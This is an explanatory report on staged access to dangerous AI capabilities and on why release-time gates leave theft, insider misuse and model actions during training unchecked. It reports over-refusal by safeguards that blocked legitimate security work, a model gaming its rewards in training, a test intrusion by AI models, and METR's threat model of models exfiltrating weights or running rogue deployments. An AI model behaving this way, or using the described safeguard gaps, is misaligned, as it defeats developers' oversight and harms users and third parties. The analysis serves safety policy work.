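# Staged access to dangerous AI capabilities, and whether controls at release leave earlier stages unchecked

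## What staged access is, and the stages in which a model is built

Staged access means giving different people different amounts of access to an AI model's abilities and widening that access in steps. Companies use it for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could seriously help someone cause mass harm or let a model cause such harm itself. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Anthropic offered it only to partner organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

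The restriction to partners was a gate, meaning a check that a model, or a person's access to it, must pass before moving to the next stage. It applied at release, when a company makes a model available to outsiders. But training had given the model its skill at attacking software well before then, and Anthropic already held its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The question is how far a gate at release can contain an ability that already exists inside the company, and what earlier gates could add.

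### From training data to outside fine-tuning

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides model development into six stages, from collecting data to updating a finished product. Tracing where a dangerous capability might escape requires a slightly longer list that includes testing, internal use, weight storage and fine-tuning by outsiders, because different people have access to the model at each of these points. The stages overlap, and developers often return to earlier ones, so the order is only approximate.

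A developer starts by choosing data. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined public web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models had generated. Engineers then clean the data by removing duplicates, and some developers also use data filtering to take out material that contains dangerous knowledge. There is no model to misuse at this stage, but these decisions determine what the model will have the chance to learn.

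Pre-training is the first and largest training stage. The developer trains the model on an enormous body of text and code for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, called a base model, has broad knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant. Normally only the developer's engineers have access to it, though some developers rent the machines from another firm.

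Post-training turns the base model into a useful assistant or agent. Developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it towards whatever earned a high score. This stage includes refusal training, which makes the model decline harmful requests. Anthropic and other developers also pay outside workers to compare the model's answers and try to provoke bad ones, so more people come into contact with it than in earlier stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used, and less from making models bigger. A check on the base model alone would therefore miss some of what the finished model can do.

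Testing takes place both during and after post-training. Anthropic saves copies of a model at several points in training and also keeps a "helpful only" version without safeguards against misuse, which testers use to find out what the model can do without those limits. Their results show whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance that triggers stronger protections. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations, whose tests covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control.

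Internal use means use by the developer's own staff and systems. It may start before release, and it may continue for a model that the company never releases. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, report that developers increasingly use highly capable models for AI research itself, with little outside oversight. These models often run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than customers get, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). The same paper describes internal use as upstream of release, because a company that uses its strongest model to develop the next one is already shaping what the public will later receive.

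The company has to store the weights from the first saved copy onwards, so this stage overlaps with most of the others. Anyone who holds the weights can run and change the model without the company's knowledge. Normally only a limited number of employees hold them, but an intruder or a disloyal insider could too. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that the danger is greatest at organisations that handle several versions of a model or keep a version without safeguards to use in research. A thief who took that version would bypass every protection.

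Before release, the developer usually builds a product around the model, with a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests or answers. Customers use the model through a website or an API, which lets their own software send it requests, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Some developers instead release an open-weight model, meaning they publish the weights for anyone to download and can't recall them afterwards. Even when a model is available only through an API, others can copy some of its abilities by training another model on its answers, a process called distillation.

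The last stage is fine-tuning by outsiders. People who have downloaded an open-weight model can retrain it as they like, and some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models through an API. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a safety test of one model does not carry over to altered copies of it. The developer may never learn that those copies exist.

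### Ability, inclination and access

A control at any of these stages can act on what a model can do, what it is inclined to do, or who can use it. The choice of data and the training that follows mostly determine what the model can do. Refusal training changes what it is inclined to do. A model that declines to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and a different prompt or a little more training may bring that ability out. Access tiers are the levels of a staged-access programme, each with its own entry conditions and limits. They determine who can use the model and how much, but do not change its abilities.

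OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber is a clear case of a change in inclination. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a version of GPT-5.5 trained mainly to be "more permissive" on security tasks, so that it would carry out a wider range of requests. OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable than the ordinary model, and did not expect it to do better on every test of cyber skill.

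A developer can give different users different levels of access to the same model. In June 2026 Anthropic launched one underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. When a Fable 5 request touches on cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or distillation, separate AI systems called classifiers detect it and pass it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. The successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, use the same arrangement. On a test of scientific research, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 74.6% for the public version and 75.3% for the restricted one, and attributes the gap to tasks where the public version's safeguards intervened.

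Bowen and colleagues count trained refusals and classifiers together as "refusal". That is reasonable from a customer's point of view, since both leave a request unanswered, but the difference matters a good deal away from the point of release. Trained refusals are part of the weights, whereas classifiers run separately, so a thief who copied only the weights would get the refusals without the classifiers. Trained refusals also offer little protection once someone else has the weights. Toh and Jain cite Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing.

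For this reason Bowen and colleagues want companies to test a model both with and without its safeguards. If the version without safeguards shows no dangerous ability, the company can probably release the model, perhaps even its weights, because removing the safeguards would expose little danger. If the model has a dangerous ability but reliably refuses to use it, they would accept access through an API, provided the company keeps the weights secret and protects them against theft. If it refuses unreliably, they want the company to withhold it until its safeguards improve. The scheme depends on tests that reveal what the model can do, but Bowen and colleagues concede that tests can only establish a minimum, since better prompts or tools may draw out more.

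They also concede that ability and inclination are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so a finished model may never exist without its safeguards. A company that wants to test a model without safeguards then has to build one specially and guard its weights too, as with Anthropic's "helpful only" version.

### From GPT-2 to the programmes of 2026

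Developers first argued publicly over staged release when the ability at issue was writing plausible text. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model in four sizes, and published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters (weights). Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) gave the company's reasons in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. OpenAI feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media, and wanted to learn from the smaller models before releasing the larger ones. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, nine months after the announcement. Meanwhile, four academic partners studied the larger versions under a legal agreement or through a controlled interface, and OpenAI monitored online forums for misuse. It found people discussing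 misuse but no direct evidence of it, and admitted that states and other skilled groups are much harder to observe.

Meanwhile, students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University replicated GPT-2 independently of OpenAI. One chose not to publish, while another group published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that, because the smaller versions and a description were already public, withholding the rest could not stop a motivated group. The delay allowed time to study the risks, but it did not restrict anyone who could train their own model.

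OpenAI also had no way to take GPT-2 back once people had downloaded it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argued that developers should instead keep a model on their own servers and give users access to some of its abilities and not others. The developer can then watch how people use the model, shut down accounts and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful. This is possible because a trained model is a tool, which people can use without seeing the file, as well as information, which they can copy and alter. The paper argued that sharing only part of the information gains little, because users end up with either too little to run the model or enough to do anything with it. Its example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users could either get nothing out of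 it or find a substitute for the missing code online.

Shevlane split the necessary controls into two groups. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. A developer that does not want its model giving medical diagnoses could limit the model's ability by removing medical text from the training data, or limit access by turning away users who want diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building their own version to escape the use controls. Shevlane included strong security against the theft of weights in this second group, so even in this early account, controls at release depended on protection at an earlier stage. Critics objected that the scheme would concentrate power in the companies. Shevlane replied that regulators or other outside bodies could make the decisions about access.

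*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's GPT-2 report before moving to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, set out six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open. More open models are easier for outsiders to study and harder for developers to control. Solaiman treated gating as a further choice that developers can add at several of these levels, but doubted that it works well for downloads, since approved users can pass on the file. Staged release is also vulnerable to leaks. The weights of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, leaked 12 days after the company began offering it through a hosted service. *Beyond Release* (2025) added that who can really use an available model also depends on money, computing power and skill.

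OpenAI released GPT-2 one size at a time, and everyone could download each version on the same day. The programmes of 2026 instead give only users the company has vetted access to a particular ability, such as exploiting software flaws, often inside a model that the public already uses for everything else. Shevlane mentioned an earlier example, a Google image service that let only some customers use its feature for recognising the faces of certain celebrities. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) developed the idea for cybersecurity under the name "differential access". It proposed promoting the least risky abilities widely, managing access to riskier ones, and denying the most dangerous to everyone except a few defenders. It argued for this exception on the grounds that attackers can get similar abilities in other ways, such as through open-weight models, theft, or building their own, so a total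 ban would mostly deprive defenders.

OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, had three levels by May 2026: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as authorised attacks on a client's systems. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers for security teams in October. Anthropic's restricted Mythos models are open to vetted life scientists as well as cyberdefenders. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reported that OpenAI gave a later hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers first and planned to extend it to a wider group of approved customers within weeks.

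## Access tiers at release: how programmes for vetted users work

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 because defenders and attackers often make requests for software security help that look the same. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", whose sender may want to fix the program or break into it. Safeguards that block all ambiguous requests also block honest security staff, so OpenAI decided to check who was asking.

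GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out the same month, was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. Classifiers detected suspicious requests and rerouted them to a weaker model, GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, users rerouted this way could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access. Individuals verified their identity on a web page, and companies asked their OpenAI representative to enrol a whole team. Researchers who wanted a model with fewer refusals could ask to join an invitation-only level.

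OpenAI wanted very few people to need vetted access. But by April it was planning for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and had added higher tiers, with a separately tuned model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, at the top. In May it introduced three access levels around GPT-5.5. By November the programme was called Daybreak, and its two vetted levels were Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

### One applicant's route through the tiers

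Suppose a security analyst at a small firm wants to check that the firm has properly fixed a published flaw in its software. The surest way is to write an attack on the flaw and try it. In May OpenAI published examples of how its models answered this kind of request at different access levels. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 either blocked the conversation or declined to write the attack and instead offered a tool for finding affected versions of the software. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote a working attack and a test server to run it on.

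The next example was a request to run the attack against a live system. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and offered to help check systems that the user's organisation owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model for the top tier, wrote a tool for attacking live systems and reported a successful run on the test server. The request included no evidence that the analyst had permission to attack the live system. At this level OpenAI relies heavily on vetting users beforehand.

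The analyst can reach the middle level alone. Under OpenAI's rules in force by November 2026, an individual applicant must be at least 18, have a paid plan, and sign in with a physical security key, a small device that proves who is using the account. OpenAI disables passwords and texted or emailed codes for that account, then verifies the applicant's identity, but completing these steps does not guarantee approval. The steps make it harder for someone to take over a vetted user's account, one of the threats OpenAI planned for in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

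Individuals can't apply for the top level, so the analyst's employer must apply. OpenAI's form for organisations, *Request Trusted Access for Cyber*, asks for the firm's identity, a main contact, its relationship with OpenAI and how it plans to use the models. The person who submits the form then completes a government ID check and supplies basic business information.

The evidence of a firm's purpose is therefore mostly its own account. OpenAI may ask for more, but it also relies on a contract. The firm guarantees that its answers are true, agrees to report changes and suspected misuse, and takes responsibility for everything its staff do with the access. If a breach of the rules leads a third party to claim damages from OpenAI, the firm must pay, and the usual limits on its liability do not apply. These terms should matter to an established company, but they would matter much less to a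 criminal behind a shell company with no assets.

After a firm is approved, the looser settings stay off until it switches them on for particular staff or projects. On most newer models, the analyst also has to turn them on for each request. The firm may not resell the access or build it into a product for its own customers.

| Level | Who can apply | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Models tuned for cybersecurity |
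|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

Firms that get the extra approval for GPT-6 Cyber can use it through the API only from network addresses on OpenAI's list.

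### What OpenAI records and how it withdraws access

Vetted users get looser limits, but OpenAI still monitors them because vetting happens only once, before the work starts. A fast classifier picks out messages about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and a slower reasoning model checks those messages and blocks answers that break the rules. An account that triggers enough warnings gets a deeper automated review, and sometimes a human one.

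Some business customers use OpenAI's models under an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, in which the company does not keep their requests or the answers. Trusted Access does not include it by default. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI warned that it might limit Zero Data Retention for its most permissive models, especially when customers reach them through another company's platform, where OpenAI may know less about the user and the purpose.

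The system card helps explain the concern. A user can split a harmful project into steps that are each acceptable and spread them over many sessions, accounts and tools. A company that keeps no record can judge each step only in isolation. By November OpenAI had partly solved this problem for GPT-6 Cyber by requiring customers with Zero Data Retention to set up an additional system, called Private Safety Processing, to use the model.

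OpenAI can respond to a suspicious account in stages. It may add monitoring, block more kinds of request, prompt the user to apply for trusted access, or remove the most sensitive biology and cybersecurity abilities. In serious cases it suspends or bans the account. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter refusal setting, which it turns on for accounts it considers risky. In effect, OpenAI assigns these accounts to a tier below the ordinary one.

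The contract for organisations lets OpenAI end a firm's access at its "sole discretion", without a refund. OpenAI can also raise the requirements for everyone, as when it gave individual members until 1 October 2026 to get a security key or lose access. It can retire a model entirely, and plans to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API in February 2027. OpenAI can do all this because the weights stay on servers it controls. However, a user who loses access keeps any attack program the model has already written for them.

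### What the limits on GPT-6 Astra hold back

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High, for cybersecurity. OpenAI meant that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

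OpenAI restricted advanced cybersecurity work with GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. Two days later it released the model to a limited set of Daybreak organisations and then, within days, to paying customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Members of Daybreak Blue were supposed to get looser refusals on Astra next, but they were still waiting in November.

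OpenAI measured the effect of its safeguards by testing Astra on the same kinds of task with ordinary safeguards and with the looser Blue settings. When the task was to write a working attack that proves a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% with ordinary safeguards and 92% with the Blue settings. On tasks that imitate an authorised attack on a client, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. These gaps come almost entirely from the safeguards. A third test covered a much wider range of cyber requests, many of them beyond what Blue is for, and Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with the Blue settings.

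The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards against cyberattacks off and published the results in December 2026. It tested them on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to work out on their own how to take administrator control of the part of the network that held the company's research. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

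Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

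The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No security team was watching the network, and AISI had turned off one important protection because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI regards the results as a minimum, since a larger budget, better supporting software or a human partner could improve them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought the simulated network was probably better protected than many real ones, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the hardest cyber task in five hours and for $50*.

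UNIAN also reports OpenAI's reply that the public version has stricter limits and that users need separate vetting for its cybersecurity functions. This is a fair but limited answer. AISI tested what the model can do with its safeguards switched off, so it did not measure how hard they are to get past. Most of the evidence on that comes from OpenAI's system card. Without the separate classifiers, Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies tried to break the full set of safeguards and found no failure serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new ways to get help with attacks, which it says it has since addressed. It also thinks some general-purpose methods of defeating the safeguards probably still exist.

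### Who should decide

OpenAI says no company should pick and choose who gets to defend themselves. It wants to use clear criteria, such as verified identity, and to automate the decisions over time. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. The lower tier roughly follows this principle. The upper tier follows it less closely, because OpenAI reviews each application and also judges how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general. Paying for the service does not guarantee a place.

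Anthropic took the more selective approach with Project Glasswing, choosing about 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, to get access to Claude Mythos Preview. A company that selects its partners can start quickly and knows who they are, but it also decides which parts of the economy get protection first. Governments can intervene too, as the United States did in June 2026 with orders that limited some releases.

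Toh and Jain propose the Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM), in which an outside body, rather than the developer, would assign each system to an access tier. The learning tier is open even to anonymous users. In the research and development tier, users register and the provider records what they do. The most capable systems go in a frontier tier for vetted organisations, with full logging and no public weights. The outside body would assess each system's capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared purpose and safety record. It would then place the system in the highest tier that any of these criteria indicated, so a developer could not get a powerful model into the open tier by calling it educational.

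Toh and Jain consider three candidates for assigning access tiers. Developers can do it quickly, but nobody checks their work. Legislators have the authority, but their thresholds are crude and slow to change. Toh and Jain prefer an independent evaluation body, such as a national AI safety institute, with an international organisation publishing common criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes standards for internet protocols.

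MAIAM is hard to apply to the programmes of 2026 because it sorts systems, while they sort the users of a single system. Applied strictly, it would put Astra in the frontier tier, even though OpenAI sells a restricted version to ordinary subscribers. A good safety record can widen access within a tier but can't move a system to a lower one. A regulator would have to either end sales of the restricted version to the public or treat that version as a separate system. The second option seems workable, but the regulator would then have to test the safeguards as well as the model, and keep testing them as they changed.

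### How many people to let in

A small group of users is easier to monitor, and if its members maintain widely used software, their fixes protect everyone who uses it. Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The argument for broader access is that attackers also target hospitals, small firms and local governments, which would never be on a list of 40. OpenAI also argued when it launched its programme that models with similar abilities would soon be widely available, some with open weights, so defenders should get a head start.

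The first weeks of Glasswing support the argument that exclusivity does not last. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's earlier network test, a simulated attack in 32 steps, which it finished in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI rated the two models' attack skills about the same, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so the public did not gain everything that Anthropic's partners had, but Anthropic's limits on access kept the underlying ability rare for only a few weeks. AISI now thinks that in 2027 open-weight models could match the skills it saw in Astra, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

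Staging arguably adds little when the weights stay with the company. If a developer tests its model thoroughly, leaves a margin for error, makes the safeguards hard to defeat and monitors how people use it, a slow rollout will reveal few new problems. Most new models are also only slightly better than the last, so there is no large jump in capability to introduce gradually. By the same reasoning, staging matters more when a company does those things badly, or when a model is a large step forward. Both conditions seemed to apply in 2026. OpenAI itself expected some ways past its safeguards to remain, and AISI's test separated Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol completely. A lighter kind of staging would withhold fine-tuning and the company's best agent software at first, though customers can often build their own agent software.

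### Separate settings or separate models

Daybreak Blue changes the safeguards around a model that everyone already uses, while Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has tuned separately. Changing the safeguards is simpler, since OpenAI can reverse the change for one account and the user keeps the full strength of the main model.

A separately tuned model can gain new skills as well as refuse fewer requests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4-Cyber to examine compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches its users, without the original code. But the permissive behaviour is then part of the weights, so the company has another valuable file to guard. It also has to keep making new versions. GPT-5.5-Cyber appeared in May 2026, and by November OpenAI was telling that model's remaining users to move to a newer one.

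Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, which Anthropic offers to different users under different names. Fable 5's classifiers send sensitive requests to a weaker model, so ordinary users usually get some answer instead of a refusal, and Anthropic can restrict one subject without weakening the model on others. The restriction works only if the classifiers recognise the request. Holding back an entire model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, avoids that problem but also keeps the public from using it for harmless work. The Decoder reports that AISI sees attack skills as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, developers will find it hard to confine those skills to a specialist model.

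OpenAI uses both methods in biology too. It reserves GPT-Rosalind, a specialised life sciences model, for vetted users, and its Trusted Access for Biology Research programme lets approved organisations get higher-risk answers from the main models. OpenAI describes that programme as open to organisations, without the route for individuals that it offers in cybersecurity. The programme relies on institutions to vouch for the work and on reviews of each applicant's plans.

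### How access leaks

Unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, describes a handful of people in a private chat group, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor. They combined that person's access with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. More than two weeks later they were still using the model, though reportedly not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

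David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought a leak was "bound to happen". About 40 companies had access, which probably meant thousands of people, and he argued that each addition to the list made a leak more likely. That is a sound reason to keep a programme small, but according to Bloomberg the group got in through a contractor, so a shorter list of partners would not have kept them out. Lindner's claim that China must already have the model is a guess based on how easily the chat group got in.

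The incident shows how much a programme's security depends on people who never apply to it. OpenAI's security keys, named users and approved projects protect the route that customers take, but contractors, testers and suppliers may reach the model by other routes, which the company has to control separately. Because Anthropic still held the weights, it could in principle shut the group out after finding it.

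### What the limits cost legitimate users

Stricter safeguards also stop some legitimate work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 99% to 95.3%. OpenAI warned that Astra would cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" and that its monitoring might interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review an interrupted task and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

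OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from finding their own weaknesses, Fried reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Matin replied that without the right safeguards, the same abilities could make attackers more effective.

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, was investigating an intrusion that OpenAI's models had carried out during a test. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026), its security team first gave the attack logs to Claude Opus and Claude Fable. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack code and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines and used it to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600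 events.

Running the model locally also meant that the stolen passwords and other credentials in the logs never had to leave the company. But the closed models had failed a legitimate user during an attack, while an open-weight model with no access controls had worked. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which should help next time. Joining is little use to a firm that applies only after an attack has begun, though, since reviewing and verifying new users takes time, as OpenAI had warned in April.

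## Which harms a check at release can stop, and which it cannot

The programmes described so far can control what outsiders do with a model because every customer's request arrives at the company's own servers. Some routes to harm involve no such request. The argument against relying on a release gate, whether it consists of safety tests, filters, vetting or all of these, has three steps:

1. A gate stops only harm that has to pass through it.
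2. Some routes to harm start from the trained model itself, which exists before release.
3. So a release gate leaves those routes open, however strict it is.

The first step is almost true by definition, but a release check can also affect earlier stages. A company that expects to fail the check may change how it trains the model, and the results of release tests may lead it to guard the weights better. OpenAI's delays to the development of GPT-6 Astra are an example. These effects depend on the company choosing to act early, because the check doesn't require it to.

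Whether the second step holds depends on the source of the danger. If the weights contain a dangerous capability, the step holds from the first saved copy that has it. If the danger comes from the finished product, such as its web access or its millions of users, there may be little to fear before release.

### Five routes to harm

Release gates are built to stop misuse by outside users, who get access to the model only through those gates. A criminal who asks for attack code through the API has to get past identity checks, trained refusals and classifiers, and risks being banned.

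Theft of the weights bypasses a check at release, because the thief runs the model without the company's filters. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), think that a model in internal use is probably no easier to steal than a released one, and may be harder. But they expect internal models to attract more thieves if the gap between internal and public models widens, so holding a model back may make theft more tempting.

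A check at release also cannot stop misuse by staff. An employee or contractor may already have access to a version without safeguards, and might use it alone or on behalf of a foreign government or a criminal group. Filters built for customers don't cover requests sent through internal tools.

A check at release also cannot stop a model from doing something harmful that nobody asked for while the company is still training it, testing it or using it internally. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents in 2026, including the intrusion at Hugging Face.

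A check at release can only partly stop harm from altered and copied versions of a model. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model, or distils a closed one from its answers, starts with something the company released. The company can therefore limit what they have to work with by keeping the weights private, refusing to sell fine-tuning or watching for customers who collect answers in bulk. But the new version does not go back through the company's checks.

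### METR's case

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, made this argument in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. At the time, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety policies focused on testing before release, as did much of the work of outside evaluators, including METR.

METR compared testing before release to ordinary product safety. Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards because the main danger is to customers, who use the product only after it goes on sale. The same approach would suit AI if most of the risk came from malicious customers or mass adoption. But a powerful model can endanger people who never use it, even while it is still on the company's own machines. METR named three such dangers: theft, misuse by staff, and models that pursue goals nobody intended. Such a model might sabotage research, copy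 its own weights out of the company or win over human supporters. Testing just before release does little about theft and comes too late for anything that happens during training or internal use.

METR offered dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology as a better comparison, since their developers must take strong security measures long before anyone uses the result. It grouped clinical trials with product testing, but medicines fit that group less well than cars and toys do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that drug companies must submit detailed plans and results to the American regulator before and during testing. Regulators can evidently check earlier stages even when the end product is an ordinary purchase.

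METR argued that training is much less reversible than release. A company that finds outsiders misusing its model can withdraw the model from its API, which ends the risk from those users. It can also stop internal use. But stopping training does not end the risk of theft, because someone may steal the weights even after all use has stopped.

This point has limits. METR notes that the risk depends on security being weak. A company could also delete every copy of the weights, though it would lose what it had spent on training, and a thief who already had a copy would keep it. Companies can undo part of a training run too. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview in February 2026 after the model began to game its rewards, then resumed from a copy saved before the model had learned the behaviour.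 This removed the behaviour, but Anthropic still held the weights of a very capable model. Finally, the contrast holds only for release through an API, because publishing the weights is at least as hard to undo as training.

If training is the hard step to reverse, the decision to start training needs its own check. METR wanted companies to forecast a planned model's capabilities and avoid building models that their safeguards could not handle. It asked them to secure their weights before developing anything more powerful, monitor internal use, and test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also wanted companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and protect whistleblowers. METR conceded that keeping a model secret gives some protection against theft, which disclosure would weaken.

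A few months later, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) proposed a way to put the earlier test into practice. Companies already had policies that tied a model's risk level to the protections required before release. The paper recommended that they also apply these policies before giving staff access, with tests of whether the model could deceive its developers or escape their control.

METR then tried an assessment that did not depend on releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored those models. METR assessed whether the companies' AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly have started a small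 one but could not have made it hard to stop. The exercise held the companies only weakly accountable, because they could redact information and withdraw without public notice. It is still evidence that, by early 2026, models could cause harm through their own actions whether or not they had been released.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented and only illustrate how the routes combine. Suppose a company has a model with dangerous capabilities. Without a release gate, the yearly chance of serious harm is 4% from outside users, 1% from theft, 0.5% from staff, 1% from the model's own actions and 1.5% from altered or copied versions.

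If the routes are independent, the chance that none of the five causes harm is 0.96 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.985, or about 0.922. The chance that at least one does is about 7.8%. The table shows what happens when the company adds a gate.

| Route | Passes the release gate? | No gate | Gate stops 90% | Perfect gate | Gate stops 90%, half the blocked risk returns as theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
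| Outside users | Yes | 4% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Theft of weights | No | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2.8% |
| Misuse by staff | No | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Model's own actions | No | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Altered or copied versions | In part | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| At least one route | | 7.8% | 4.3% | 3.9% | 6.1% |

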